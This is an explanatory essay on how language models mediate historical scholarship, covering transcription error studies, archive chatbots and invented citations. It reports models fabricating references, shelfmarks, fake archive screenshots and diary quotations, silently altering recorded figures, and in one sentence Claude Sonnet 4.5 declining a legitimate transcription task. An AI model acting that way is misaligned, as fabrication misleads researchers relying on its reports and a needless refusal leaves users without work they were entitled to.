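# Risks of language models mediating historical and archival scholarship

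## How historians work and where language models enter

Historians reconstruct the past from records that other people made, kept and catalogued. Many now do part of this work with language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and so able to write, summarise and answer questions. Historians use them to transcribe old handwriting, search collections, summarise sources, suggest reading and draft prose, and each use puts a program between the scholar and the document. Critics raise four main worries: anachronism (placing words, ideas or assumptions in a period where they do not belong); invented sources; the neglect of minority and non-English archives; and a loss of interpretive diversity (the range of defensible accounts of the same past that a scholarly community maintains).

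### From record to published claim

Suppose a historian wants to know whom the royal prison of colonial Havana held in 1840, and on what charges. The prison's clerks kept logbooks, and the British Library's Endangered Archives Programme is digitising those from 1836 to 1898. They cover thousands of men, women and children, free and enslaved, according to the project's public page, *Havana’s Royal Prison Logbooks (1836-98)*. In *The Machine’s Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026), a historian of slavery and one of the project's four leaders, writes that the registers record each prisoner's name, age, legal condition and alleged offence, the authority that made the arrest, and what became of the person.

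The logbooks first had to survive fire, damp, war and office clear-outs, which destroy a great deal of paperwork. Archivists then decide which surviving records to keep, and this archival selection follows the priorities of an institution and a period. A colonial administration had reasons to keep proof of its decisions but few reasons to keep what its prisoners thought of them. Archivists also write a finding aid, a catalogue or guide that describes what an archive holds and how they have arranged it. Its wording affects which records later researchers find. If it lists a volume only as "prison administration", a student of slavery may never open it. When records are digitised, someone also decides which boxes to photograph. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, stress that human decisions, institutional habits and luck have all shaped a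 digitised document before any user sees it, and that copying can lose evidence such as a change of ink or handwriting.

The historian then has to read the volume's nineteenth-century notarial hand and practice source criticism, which means examining who made a document, when and why, and how far to trust it. A clerk of a colonial state filled in the offence column, so it records what the authorities alleged, which may not be what the prisoner did. The historian also has to check provenance, the record of where a document came from and who has held it, because a lost volume or a later recopying could change the totals.

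Even a simple count from a prison register takes judgement. If the clerks entered prisoners on the day they arrived, the pages for 1840 list that year's admissions. A man jailed in 1838 and still inside in 1840 appears in an earlier volume, while a woman admitted in January 1840 may have left in February. Counting the entries for 1840 is therefore different from counting the people the prison held that year, and only someone who knows how the register works will notice.

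The historian next compares the register with court files, official letters and the work of other scholars, who may have counted or explained the same arrests differently. A footnote to the published claim then gives the archive, volume and page. Sanjurjo calls this footnote a provenance record. In *The Graduate Program*, Columbia University's Department of History asks students for "careful and complete citation of the ideas and evidence" behind an argument. Such citation lets a sceptical reader find the page and check the claim.

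### How the models work

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues explain in *LLMs4All* (2025), developers run the model through an enormous body of text and have it predict hidden words or the next word. Each miss leads to a small adjustment of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model picks up grammar, style and a good deal of factual knowledge this way without anyone labelling the text. What it computes is a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

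P(next token | all earlier tokens)

The program writes by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. Given a passage about colonial Cuba that breaks off at "sentenced to two hundred", a model may well rank "lashes" near the top. That is a reasonable guess for documents of this kind, but it is not evidence of the sentence given to the man on this page. The choice of token also usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Piotr Jaskulski of the Polish Academy of Sciences' Institute of History considers this a significant problem for historians in the institute's *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again*.

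Developers and users can adapt a trained model to a task by fine-tuning or prompting it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as a few hundred pages in one clerk's handwriting with correct transcriptions. In prompting, the user writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues from that text without any change to its parameters.

A vision-language model takes images as well as text as input. When it transcribes a scanned page, it predicts each token from the marks in the image and the words it has already produced. Its expectations about language help it read unclear ink, but can also lead it to produce words that aren't on the page. Such models have changed optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of page images into machine-readable text. In *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), a post on the history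 website Active History, the library researcher Chloë Farr attributes this change to the AI industry's need for more text. Developers had used up the text available on the web and got poor results from AI-generated text, so they turned to PDFs and physical documents, which required better OCR. Archives have benefited, but Farr warns that many of these tools produce output better suited to data mining than to the searchable archives most historians want.

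It matters a great deal to historians where a model's answer comes from. A model given only a question answers from whatever its parameters retain about the subject from training, while one that is also given documents can draw on those. Jaskulski gives the example of asking for the administrative history of the village of Pruty Niżne in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which treats the model as an oracle and usually disappoints. Asking for a summary of the theme of hunger in a set of Civil War diaries, with the diaries supplied, can give good and useful results. Even then, the model's training still affects which passages the summary picks up and how it words them.

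Historians disagree about how much token prediction limits what language models can do. The University of Washington Department of History's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes the models as "word guessing machines" that fit data into existing frameworks, and treats the idea of a model doing historical work as a category error. *Generative AI and History in 2025*, a historian's review from the same year, rejects the dismissal of models as "autocomplete on steroids" because of what they had by then produced, including a 7,000-word survey of scholarship that the reviewer judged better in some respects than their own graduate essays. The review's method is sounder, because only tests can show how good a model's output is, whatever its training objective. The committee is more convincing on the narrower point that the training data are largely modern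 and that a general model may obscure what is particular to a source.

### Where a model can stand between historian and document

A model can now be involved before any historian sees the records. dh+lib's *Sifting the Digital Heap*, a notice about a study of AI for government archives, describes software that flags confidential material and picks out clusters of potentially significant correspondence for archivists to assess. Archivists decided what to keep of Havana's logbooks long before such software existed, but they are making those choices now for government emails from the 2020s, and a historian in 2080 will have to work with what they kept.

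The reading of the logbooks is where the Havana team relies on a model. It faces twelve volumes and tens of thousands of pages, with one researcher in Havana and three in Glasgow. Yaimara Izaguirre, the historian in Havana, photographed the volumes page by page in a city where power cuts last for days. The model then transcribes, under rules that assume it will make mistakes: two blind readings of the same page, a confidence level for every field, and a log of corrections in place of silent overwriting. Human researchers keep the judgements that would change the meaning of a record. (Character error rate, the share of characters that need correcting, is the usual measure of how good such a transcription is.)

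The next step after transcription is sorting. In Active History's *Can You Read Two Million Pages?* (2026), Jacob Polay describes a master's thesis that turned 20,000 early modern documents into a network too large to draw by hand, with 218,000 entities, such as people and places, and 692,000 relationships between them. Applied to the prison, the method would show which prisoners came back, who arrested them and who was arrested together. It would also involve thousands of small decisions that historians would not see, such as whether two entries for a José, aged thirty, concern one man or two. A link in the network looks the same whether the evidence for it is strong or weak.

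The historian might skip the registers and type the question into an archive assistant, a chatbot that searches a collection for relevant passages and uses a model to answer from them. The European Parliament's archives and the National Library of Luxembourg already offer one. A model can also survey the secondary literature, propose footnotes and draft the text; the Havana team tried using models to write short biographies of the prisoners. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, goes further and uses GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to work on unsolved historical problems. In the most automated case, one system reads and links the records, answers the question and writes the text, and the historian starts from the finished text.

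All of this requires a digital copy. Campbell (2025) points out in *The Historian in the Age of AI* that much of historians' material consists of undigitised archives, physical diaries, objects and interviews, which no model can access.

### Error and mediation

Models can damage this process by making mistakes. *A Large Language Model Walks Into an Archive*, from about 2024, gives a small example. A version of ChatGPT customised for handwriting transcribed an 1886 letter in which Benjamin Curtis told his sister about the birth of a daughter. It misread the baby's name, Delia Etta, as "Selia Etta". The parents had named her after Benjamin's two older sisters, Delia and Henrietta, and the siblings had lost their own parents as young children, so the mistake hid the most affecting detail in the letter. Current models may well read the "D" correctly, and in principle anyone can find and correct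 this kind of mistake by comparing the transcription with the page.

Mediation is harder to spot. A tool mediates when it changes what the historian looks at, in what order, and on what grounds a claim rests, which can happen even when every word of the output is correct. *Generative AI and History in 2025* describes a test of ChatGPT's "Deep Research" mode, dated September 2025 and run on a model the review identifies as ChatGPT 5.1. Asked for an essay on scholarship about the American state in the West, the system accurately summarised an article by the historian William Novak. But it cited a legal history blog that excerpted an American Historical Association post, which summarised a journal roundtable that discussed the article. The model could not easily get past the paywall. A reader who relied on the essay would have had an accurate account of Novak's article, even though no one in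 the chain had opened it.

Campbell describes something similar in a published study of the Great Fear, the panic that swept rural France in 1789. The researchers, none of them historians, used ChatGPT to extract information from Georges Lefebvre's 1932 book and fed it into a model of how epidemics spread. Even if the extraction was perfect, the study would still rest on what Lefebvre chose to include, and no one would have returned to the records he used.

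The prison question is a smaller example of the same thing. An assistant that looks for passages dated 1840 could return an accurate list of that year's admissions when the historian had asked a different question. Someone who had spent a week going through the pages would probably have noticed the mismatch. The University of Washington committee's main reason for caution about handing over "low-level" work such as transcription and translation is that historians gain their feel for an archive by doing that work.

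Historians have always worked through intermediaries such as catalogues, printed editions, keyword search and research assistants, which all determine what a scholar gets to see. Finn and Khosrowi accept that many of the problems with archive assistants are old, but argue that the assistants make them worse, because they are for now more opaque and error-prone than the human experts they replace, and because the conversational format hides how much interpretation has taken place. One enthusiast commenting on a LinkedIn announcement of the European Parliament archives' assistant, for example, welcomed access to history that was "not intermediated" and "not filtered". Finn and Khosrowi's point about error rates will weaken as models improve, but improvement alone will not weaken their point about opacity. A scholar can report a keyword search in a footnote and a colleague can run it again,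 while a chatbot's choice of ten documents is hard to explain and may be different the next day.

Without AI, some records would not be read at all. Sanjurjo says that AI transcription made the Havana corpus feasible, and that most of those prisoners' records would otherwise have stayed unread. The team changed how it justifies its data. For every value, its database records the model that produced it, the version, the date and whether a person has checked it. It also separates what the model read on the page from what someone inferred. An ordinary footnote implies that a historian saw the page. That may no longer be true, so readers need to know who or what read it.

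### How widely historians use them

Data on how many historians use AI are patchy. In an internal survey at the Luxembourg Centre for Contemporary and Digital History, over 90% of 60 respondents were using AI and only four had never tried it, according to C2DH's *Artificial intelligence and history* (2026). People at a centre for digital history are especially likely to use AI, so the result is weak evidence about historians in general. *A dancing bear, a colleague, or a sharpened toolbox?* (Ma, Dedema and Cox, 2026), which drew on 76 survey responses and 15 interviews with digital humanities scholars in several countries, describes adoption among them as cautious. In the United Kingdom, the University of Sheffield was still seeking participants for its survey of historians in July, according to KNHG's *University of Sheffield survey on AI use by historians* (2026). Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki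 (2025) found in *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research* that scholars in the field think disclosure is important but seldom practise it, so published work probably understates actual use.

The best-known figures on AI and historians' work come from a July 2025 study by Microsoft researchers, which ranked historians second among all occupations for "AI applicability". It found that 91% of their activities overlapped with what AI can do and that 85% of those tasks were completed. Campbell criticized the method. The researchers classified some 200,000 anonymous conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, most of whose users may not have been historians, and matched them to activities as general as "gather info from various sources". They counted a task as complete if the user approved or if another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged it done, and nobody checked whether the history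 was right.

The established uses Campbell finds include transcribing interviews and handwriting, and making a first pass for themes through more material than one person could read. Jaskulski adds extracting structured data from scanned patents, plant inventories and book catalogues. Professional guidance lags behind these uses. The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) cover only teaching. In 2025 the association also set up a two-year *Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in History Research and Publications* to propose guidelines or professional standards for research.

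## Errors in reading and transcribing documents

Transcription usually comes before any other use of a language model on archival material, so its mistakes carry over into searches, summaries and databases. Vision-language models now transcribe most pages better than older software does. But they also make more mistakes that are hard to spot, because the wrong text reads as smoothly as the right text.

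### Shapes and expectations

Older OCR software finds the lines of text on a page and identifies characters mainly by their shapes. When the ink is faint or the typeface is unfamiliar, it picks the wrong characters, often producing garble. Even a modern program built only for OCR can fail this way. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, ran one called TrOCR on eighteenth-century English print, and it turned "lords of, see Lords" into "jects of, see hards". Readers can tell from a phrase like "see hards" that the transcription is wrong.

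A vision-language model also relies on how likely words are in context, especially where the ink is unclear. If a blot leaves several readings that fit the marks about equally well, the model tends to produce the most likely word. People who read old handwriting do the same, and it usually helps, but it causes errors when the document contains something unusual, because the most likely word is then wrong.

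Vesalainen and colleagues trained TrOCR and a version of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, on the same kind of material and compared them. On about 10,000 lines of print, Qwen got 0.60% of characters wrong and TrOCR 1.05%. But Qwen also replaced "rigorously enforced" with "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the meaning, and changed "Groans of the Britains", the name of a fifth-century appeal to Rome for help, to "Gentleman of the Britains". A spellchecker would catch neither error. Many of TrOCR's errors were also real words, but Qwen's substitutions fitted their sentences more often.

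### What the character error rate measures

To calculate the character error rate (CER), a program finds the smallest number of single-character edits that separate the transcription from the correct text, and divides it by the length of the correct text:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of characters the model replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number in the correct text. Because added characters count as errors, the error rate can exceed 100% if the model adds enough extra text.

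If a model reads "García" as "Garza" on a page of 1,000 characters, it has replaced the "c" with a "z" and dropped the "í". These two errors give a character error rate (CER) of 0.2%, the same as two missing commas would. That is an excellent score, but the transcription now names a different person.

*Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately OCR systems transcribe names, dates and identifying numbers. The study used 175 pages, mostly typewritten, from the microfilmed files of government agencies under the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Human rights investigators use these files to identify victims, so errors in names matter more than errors in punctuation. The researchers marked 5,209 names (of people, places and organisations), dates and identifying numbers, and scored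 those characters separately. Every system they tested had a higher error rate in the marked passages than on the page as a whole. Gemma 4, a general vision-language model from Google, had a character error rate (CER) of 13% overall and 46% on the names of people.

Some of that gap comes from layout. If a model reads the columns of a table in the wrong order, the calculation counts errors even where the model read each name correctly. So the researchers also counted how many of the marked items appeared, letter for letter, anywhere in the output. Qwen 3.6 reproduced 85% of them and the next best system 73%. Most of the others failed to reproduce a third or more. Some of these errors were minor. DocTR, a traditional program, often missed accents and the letter "ñ". A search that tolerates two wrong characters would still find many of its names, but it cannot recover a name that a model has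 replaced with someone else's.

A system with a low median error rate can still fail badly on some pages. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the same 175 pages, Qwen 3.6 with its reasoning mode on had a median CER of 1.72%, the lowest of any system, but a mean of 11.17%. A gap that wide means that most pages were very good and a few were disastrous. For example, if ninety pages out of a hundred have a CER of 1% and the other ten have 100%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10.9%. A historian who checks only a handful of pages may not come across any of the bad ones.

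### Spelling that is too new or too old

The score also depends on what counts as the correct text. A diplomatic transcription keeps the spelling, punctuation and errors of the original, while a normalised one expands abbreviations and adapts the text for modern readers. Historians need a diplomatic transcription to date a text, identify a printer or judge how well a writer could spell. A model can mix the two without marking where it switched.

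The most detailed evidence on this comes from Russian books. Levchenko (2025), in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, ran 11 models on 1,030 pages printed between 1750 and 1800, chosen because nobody had put transcriptions of them online. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a CER of 3.36%, with single pages ranging from 0.14% to 21%. Off-the-shelf OCR programs did far worse on a 100-page sample, at 21.55% to 45.96%. A version of TrOCR that Levchenko had trained on 575 corrected pages of such books beat them all at 1.83%. (The reference text began as output from TrOCR, which Levchenko then corrected by hand, so the comparison may flatter it slightly.)

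These books were printed between two spelling reforms. Peter the Great dropped several medieval letters from secular print in 1708–1710, and the reform of 1918 dropped several more, along with the hard sign "ъ" at the ends of words. Editors have since reprinted the Russian classics in the new spelling, and Levchenko argues that the models were therefore trained mostly on modernised versions. They turned "дѣло" into "дело", as a modern edition would. Errors were far more common on letters particular to the period than overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on these letters was 9.8%, about three times its overall rate.

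The models transcribed the letter "ї" least accurately. It appears about eight times per document in the books of the 1750s to 1770s, and then "і" gradually replaces it. Qwen 2.5-VL and OpenAI's o4-mini preserved 2.1% of its occurrences, and the most successful model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preserved 30.3%. The models changed most of the rest to "і". Levchenko notes that scholars have barely documented the letter's decline. Anyone who tried to date that decline from these transcriptions would conclude that the letter had almost disappeared by 1750.

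The same models also made the text look older than it was. They inserted letters that Peter had abolished decades before these books were printed, often where Old Church Slavonic, the medieval language of the liturgy, would have had them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model at keeping "ї", also inserted the most medieval letters, about one per document. This suggests that it favoured old-looking Russian in general and did not distinguish well between periods. When Levchenko described the period in a Russian prompt, the models kept significantly more of the genuine old letters. Insertions fell from 0.23 to 0.13 per document, but that difference could be due to chance.

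Levchenko concludes that models treat old Russian as a single set of undated forms, and that they cannot learn which period a form belongs to unless their training data include dates. The first claim fits the errors well, but the second is harder to accept. Claude 3.7 inserted no medieval letters and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost none, and Levchenko could not inspect the training data of any of these models. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages come from systems that few historians would choose today.

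Models tend to modernise English spelling as well as Russian. Vesalainen and colleagues saw Qwen change "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ". In the Uruguayan files, Qwen 3.6 corrected a typist's "avejas" to "abejas" (bees) but left the misspelling "permamentes" alone. Correcting some errors and not others is worse for a historian than thorough modernisation, because a surviving misspelling makes the rest of the text look untouched.

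*Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (Clérice, Bawden and colleagues, 2026) offers medievalists a partial remedy that uses two programs. The first records the letters and abbreviations on the page, and the second expands and regularises them. Readers can compare the two versions to tell a misread letter from a bad expansion. The paper cites earlier work in which a model that did both steps at once expanded the Latin abbreviation "dia" as *diaconus* (deacon) where the correct reading was *diabolus* (devil).

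### Invented words and names

Gardella and colleagues call an error a hallucination when the transcribed text is plausible but the visual evidence on the page is missing or contradicts it. By this definition, reading a worn "e" as a "c" is an ordinary misreading, while writing a suitable word where the page has none is a hallucination.

The researchers told the models that accepted free-form instructions to preserve spelling and abbreviations, to invent nothing, and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. On a patch of microfilm so damaged that no text survived, most of the models whose output they show wrote words anyway. Different models wrote different words, which is good evidence that the words came from patterns the models had learned from Spanish text, since a faint trace of real writing would have led them towards the same reading.

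Some models added names even to clearly legible lists of people. In other documents they replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, usually where the image was easy to read. The replacements were of the same kind and fit the grammar, so the sentence still made sense. In the files of a police state, such an error could turn someone the document never mentions into a suspect or a victim, yet it would barely affect the CER.

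The study describes these cases but does not count them, so it gives no estimate of how often a historian would meet one. Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers used only models that run on their own computers, which excluded the commercial systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many archives with personal files face the same restriction, so the behaviour of downloadable models matters more to them than the scores of the best commercial ones.

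A form's structure can also lead models to invent text. Clérice and colleagues cite a 2024 study of digitised birth certificates in which models trained to transcribe and normalise text at the same time supplied middle names for people who had none.

### Telling reading from guessing

An ordinary accuracy test cannot measure how much of a correct transcription came from the image, because a good guess and a good reading of normal text give the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers need text on which guessing fails.

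In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) scrambled passages from Ancient Greek prose and medieval Arabic books, then typeset them and turned them into page images. The correct transcription was the scrambled text. In one series they moved whole words around. In another they scrambled letters but kept the word boundaries, and in the harshest version they shuffled all the letters of a sentence among its words. A system that relies on the shapes of the letters should transcribe scrambled text almost as accurately as normal text, while one that relies on familiar words should do much worse.

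They tested five vision-language models, all small enough to download and run locally, and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and Kraken. The table gives the median rise in character error rate (CER), in percentage points, from the clean text to the text with the most heavily scrambled letters.

| Kind of system | Ancient Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional programs (two) | 2.79 to 6.05 | 2.53 to 5.65 |
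| Vision-language models (five) | 12.61 to 42.45 | 10.55 to 26.24 |

In both languages, even the least affected vision-language model lost more accuracy than the most affected traditional program. Moving whole words made a difference of at most 1.65 points, so the models' expectations seem to work mostly at the level of spelling and vocabulary. The paper notes that the models may cope badly with unfamiliar strings of letters without actively repairing them. Either way, their accuracy depends on the text being the kind of language they know, and a historian may be working with dialect, code or the spelling of a barely literate writer.

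Tests on real scans showed that similar scores can hide this difference. On printed Greek editions, Kraken, which its developers had trained on such editions, and the vision-language model LightOnOCR tied at a median character error rate of 4.1%. Yet Kraken got 53% of lines exactly right and LightOnOCR only 27%. Kraken's mistakes were concentrated on fewer lines, where an editor could deal with them, while LightOnOCR's were spread over most of the text. In Arabic, 44.5% of the words that the vision-language models got wrong came out as other real words, compared with 21.9% for Kraken.

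It would be too simple to call every such word a guess. For three of the models the authors also measured how much the image contributed to each token the model wrote:

gain = log P(token | image, instruction) − log P(token | instruction)

A gain near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the token without the page image. In Greek, one model's wrong words had a lower gain than its minor accent errors, as expected if the model was guessing the words. Another model's wrong words had a higher gain than its accent errors, which means that the image contributed strongly to the wrong words.

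The researchers then tried to make the models follow the page more closely, but methods that helped in one script often did harm in the other. Favouring tokens whose probability depends on the image lowered the median CER of two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised it by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. A related method, which compares the page with a blurred copy, improved the Arabic results but had no reliable effect on the Greek. Preventing the models from writing characters outside the script barely affected the two Qwen models in Arabic but added more than 60 points to their CER in Greek. Using a language model to correct the finished text without the image helped four of seven systems in Greek and harmed six of seven in Arabic.

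Part of the reason is how models store text. The smaller Qwen model has 4,197 usable tokens under the Arabic restriction but only 769 under the Greek one, which leaves it few ways to write Greek. But another model, DeepSeek-OCR, collapsed under the Arabic restriction even though it kept about the same share of its vocabulary as the others. The paper gives no single explanation, so an archive will have to test a published fix on its own pages before adopting it.

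Those models were small, but *DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026) found a similar habit in much newer and larger ones, using handwritten sums with deliberate mistakes. A model shown 37 × 9 = 533 may transcribe the answer as 333, which is the correct product but not what is on the page. *DiploMat* used each model's other errors to estimate how many of these corrections ordinary misreading would produce by chance. GPT-6 Luna made 31 in 900 readings, when 4 were expected, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11, when 1.6 were expected. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10, with 2.9 expected, too few for a firm conclusion. In a separate test of ten downloadable models, every model would read a digit correctly when asked for that digit alone, then change it when transcribing the whole sum.

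The handwriting was modern and the rates were low, between 1% and 3.5% of readings for the three commercial models. But historians work with account books and tax rolls, where a clerk's wrong total may be evidence of carelessness or fraud. A transcription that corrects the total without noting the change removes that evidence.

### What goes missing

The Havana prison project has had more trouble with omitted text. Sanjurjo reports that the model reads the clerks' handwriting quickly and mostly accurately, but leaves out details such as a note in the margin, a second offence, or the short line saying that a prisoner died. Sanjurjo considers omission the model's characteristic error, and harder to notice than invention.

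Omissions are harder to catch than invented words because most people check a transcription by looking for each of its words on the page. An invented word fails this check because nothing on the page matches it, but every word of an incomplete transcription passes. To find a gap, the reader has to start from the page and account for every mark on it, including those in the margins. The character error rate (CER) does count missing characters, but dropping a 20-character note of a death from a 2,000-character page adds only one percentage point.

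Omissions, unlike random misspellings, can also bias a count in one direction. If a model tends to skip marginal notes, and a prison's clerks tended to record deaths in the margin, a database built from the model's transcriptions will undercount deaths at the prison.

Sanjurjo's account is one team's experience and includes no error counts, and other evidence is mixed. Gardella and colleagues also saw models skip the beginning, middle or end of a page, or repeat themselves when they reached a long row of dots. On handwritten Arabic, though, *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) attributes only 11.9% of vision-language models' errors to omission, compared with 47.7% of Tesseract's. Hallucination made up about 16% of the errors of two of the models. The categories are rough, and the percentages are shares of each system's errors, so they do not show how much text was lost in total,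 but omission is clearly not a new problem. A prison register, with its columns, later additions and crowded margins, probably gives a model more to skip than a page of continuous prose.

Teams disagree about whether losing or fabricating information is worse. *Lighthouse* (2026), a digital assistant for civil rights archives, uses older OCR transcripts covering 19,504 documents. Many of the transcripts were badly garbled. Its developers cleaned them up instead of making new ones with a vision-language model, because such models wrote fluently but were less reliable on the names of people, places and organisations. They considered it better to lose information than to fabricate it. That is sensible for a chatbot, which may repeat a false name to a user as fact. For the Havana team, which wants to know what happened to each prisoner, an unnoticed loss can do as much damage as an invention,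 although garbled OCR at least shows where the loss is.

### How well recent models read handwriting

Older software is still not the better choice for most pages. On the Uruguayan files, nearly all the vision-language models had a lower median CER than the best traditional program. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (Greif, Griesshaber and Greif, 2025) reports a similar result for thirty pages of German city directories from 1754 to 1870, mostly in blackletter type. Gemini 2.0 Flash, without special training, beat both Tesseract and the models of Transkribus, the transcription service many historians use. Its CER fell below 1% when it used the page image to correct a rough OCR transcript.

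Historian Mark Humphries made the boldest claim about models' ability to transcribe handwriting in November 2025, in Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*. Humphries and Lianne Leddy tested Gemini 3 Pro ten times on each of 50 English-language documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including letters, minutes and legal papers. The character error rate (CER) was 1.67% counting every difference, and 0.69% excluding differences in punctuation and capitalization and other ambiguous cases. Humphries puts Transkribus at about 8% on such documents without extra training and about 3% with it. Counting every difference, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.28% and OpenAI's model 16.81%. Humphries found no hallucinations, and the cost was about one cent a page.

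This is strong evidence for clear English hands of that period. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse elsewhere. In *METATR*, a multilingual benchmark, Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026) recorded a CER of 28.5% for it on handwriting, still the best result of any model they tried. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it medieval court cases in December 2025. It produced an acceptable transcription of three, the wrong number of lines for nine and nothing for two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined the task and Grok 4.1 made up a transcription. On medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, *ATHAAR* (2026) reports a CER of 16.3% to 21.7% for the related Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the systems it covers. One reader who replied to Humphries had seen Gemini skip whole lines and handle marginal notes poorly. Another, who works with seventeenth-century Dutch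 and Portuguese records, thought the difficulty of the hand mattered more than the language.

Newer models will probably narrow these gaps, but progress has been uneven. In a 2026 discussion on Generative History, Humphries reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a strict CER of 2.30%, worse than its predecessor's 1.67%, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7. By then Google had withdrawn the version of Gemini 3 Pro that set the record. Researchers on a project lasting several years cannot assume that their original model will remain available or that its replacement will be as accurate.

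More reasoning may not help much either. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave leading models questions that people find easy and traced 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception. Longer reasoning improved the models' answers on text but did little for images. The questions did not use historical documents, but transcription tests show something similar. Humphries got the best transcriptions with Gemini's reasoning at its lowest setting. In Mariño and colleagues' test, Qwen 3.6 reproduced 85% of names and other marked items exactly with reasoning off and 68% with it on.

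The errors that remain in the best transcriptions still tend towards the expected word. Humphries classed 61% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors as changes to something statistically more likely than what the writer wrote. Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* describes a way to catch errors by checking the transcription against two other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. A person looked at the page wherever either model disagreed with Gemini 3 Pro. This meant reviewing about 4% of the words, and it exposed 106 of the 139 errors that were not just punctuation or capitals. The method Greif and colleagues used, in which one model corrects a draft transcription, had stopped working by then because the newest models introduced about as many errors as they removed.

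The other 33 went unnoticed because all three models made the same mistake. About a third of these were modernised spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth reader would have caught 15 more, but the checker would have had to review about 800 flagged words instead of about 350.

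## Invented references and records

A chatbot may cite an article that nobody wrote, or give a shelfmark (the code archive staff use to find an item) for a file that does not exist. A historian can check a bad transcription against the original page, but an invented source has no original, so someone has to search for it and decide when to give up.

### How a model makes up a reference

In 2023 a researcher asked the Library of Virginia for a journal article from the 1970s. The journal, issue and date were real, and the supposed author was a noted scholar of American legal history. Rebecca Schneider, a reference librarian, writes on the library's blog that she and a colleague searched the print and digital versions of the journal, the databases JSTOR and WorldCat, printed bibliographies and the endnotes of the scholar's books, but did not find the article. Only a 300-word history post on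 a news aggregator site cited it, and only one of the three sources listed in the post existed. Schneider concluded from the style that ChatGPT had written the post.

A language model can write such a reference without looking anything up, because references follow strict patterns. Suppose someone asks for scholarship on the courts of nineteenth-century Virginia. The model starts with a surname, most likely that of someone who often writes on the subject. It then adds title words typical of that person's work, then a journal that publishes such articles, then a volume and year that fit the journal. Each choice is plausible given the earlier ones, but nothing in the process checks whether the resulting reference exists.

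The full reference for a famous article appears so often in the training text that the most likely tokens reproduce it exactly. The reference for a rarely cited article appears much less often, and the model fills in the missing details with typical ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that fits this account, in which GPT-4o made up 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Many historical subjects have a far smaller literature than either disorder.

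Shelfmarks are even easier to make up, because they are mostly numbers. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors* describes how a family historian used Gemini, without a paid subscription, to look for the wills of the Beatons of Over Compton in Dorset. She had found Richard's and Thomas's wills in the online catalogue of the UK's National Archives. Gemini told her there was also a 1652 will for a Francis Beaton, which was believable because Richard's will mentioned a son called Francis. When she asked for help finding it, Gemini gave her four different reference numbers in PROB 11/221, a genuine part of the catalogue that holds wills of the period. The magazine reports that Gemini generated false records and fake screenshots of the archive's website.

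An invented shelfmark in a real series can also match a real volume. It then passes a quick catalogue check, and only someone who opens the volume will find that the cited document is not there.

Training may make such guesses more likely. Suppose developers give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing a reference correctly would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by declining to answer, so training on those scores would teach it to guess. If developers deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and declining to answer would be the better policy. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this contributes to the behaviour of any particular commercial model.

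Models sometimes acknowledge that they have no information about a source. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026), a historian of Japan, describes a test using the wartime diary of a Japanese schoolgirl, Setsuko S., which her family printed privately in 2019 and which is not online. Sand had translated one paragraph for students. In it Setsuko, who was living in the Japanese countryside, responds to a newspaper report about the Battle of Saipan. After the spring 2026 semester, Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko had said about Saipan. DeepSeek answered that it knew of no public record of such a diary. The standard version of ChatGPT invented several lines of quotation. Gemini Pro described Setsuko as a typist on Saipan and said her diary began "Now begins our cave life", a phrase that popular accounts online attribute to an unidentified Japanese soldier. When Sand asked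 for sources, ChatGPT and Gemini added more invented detail.

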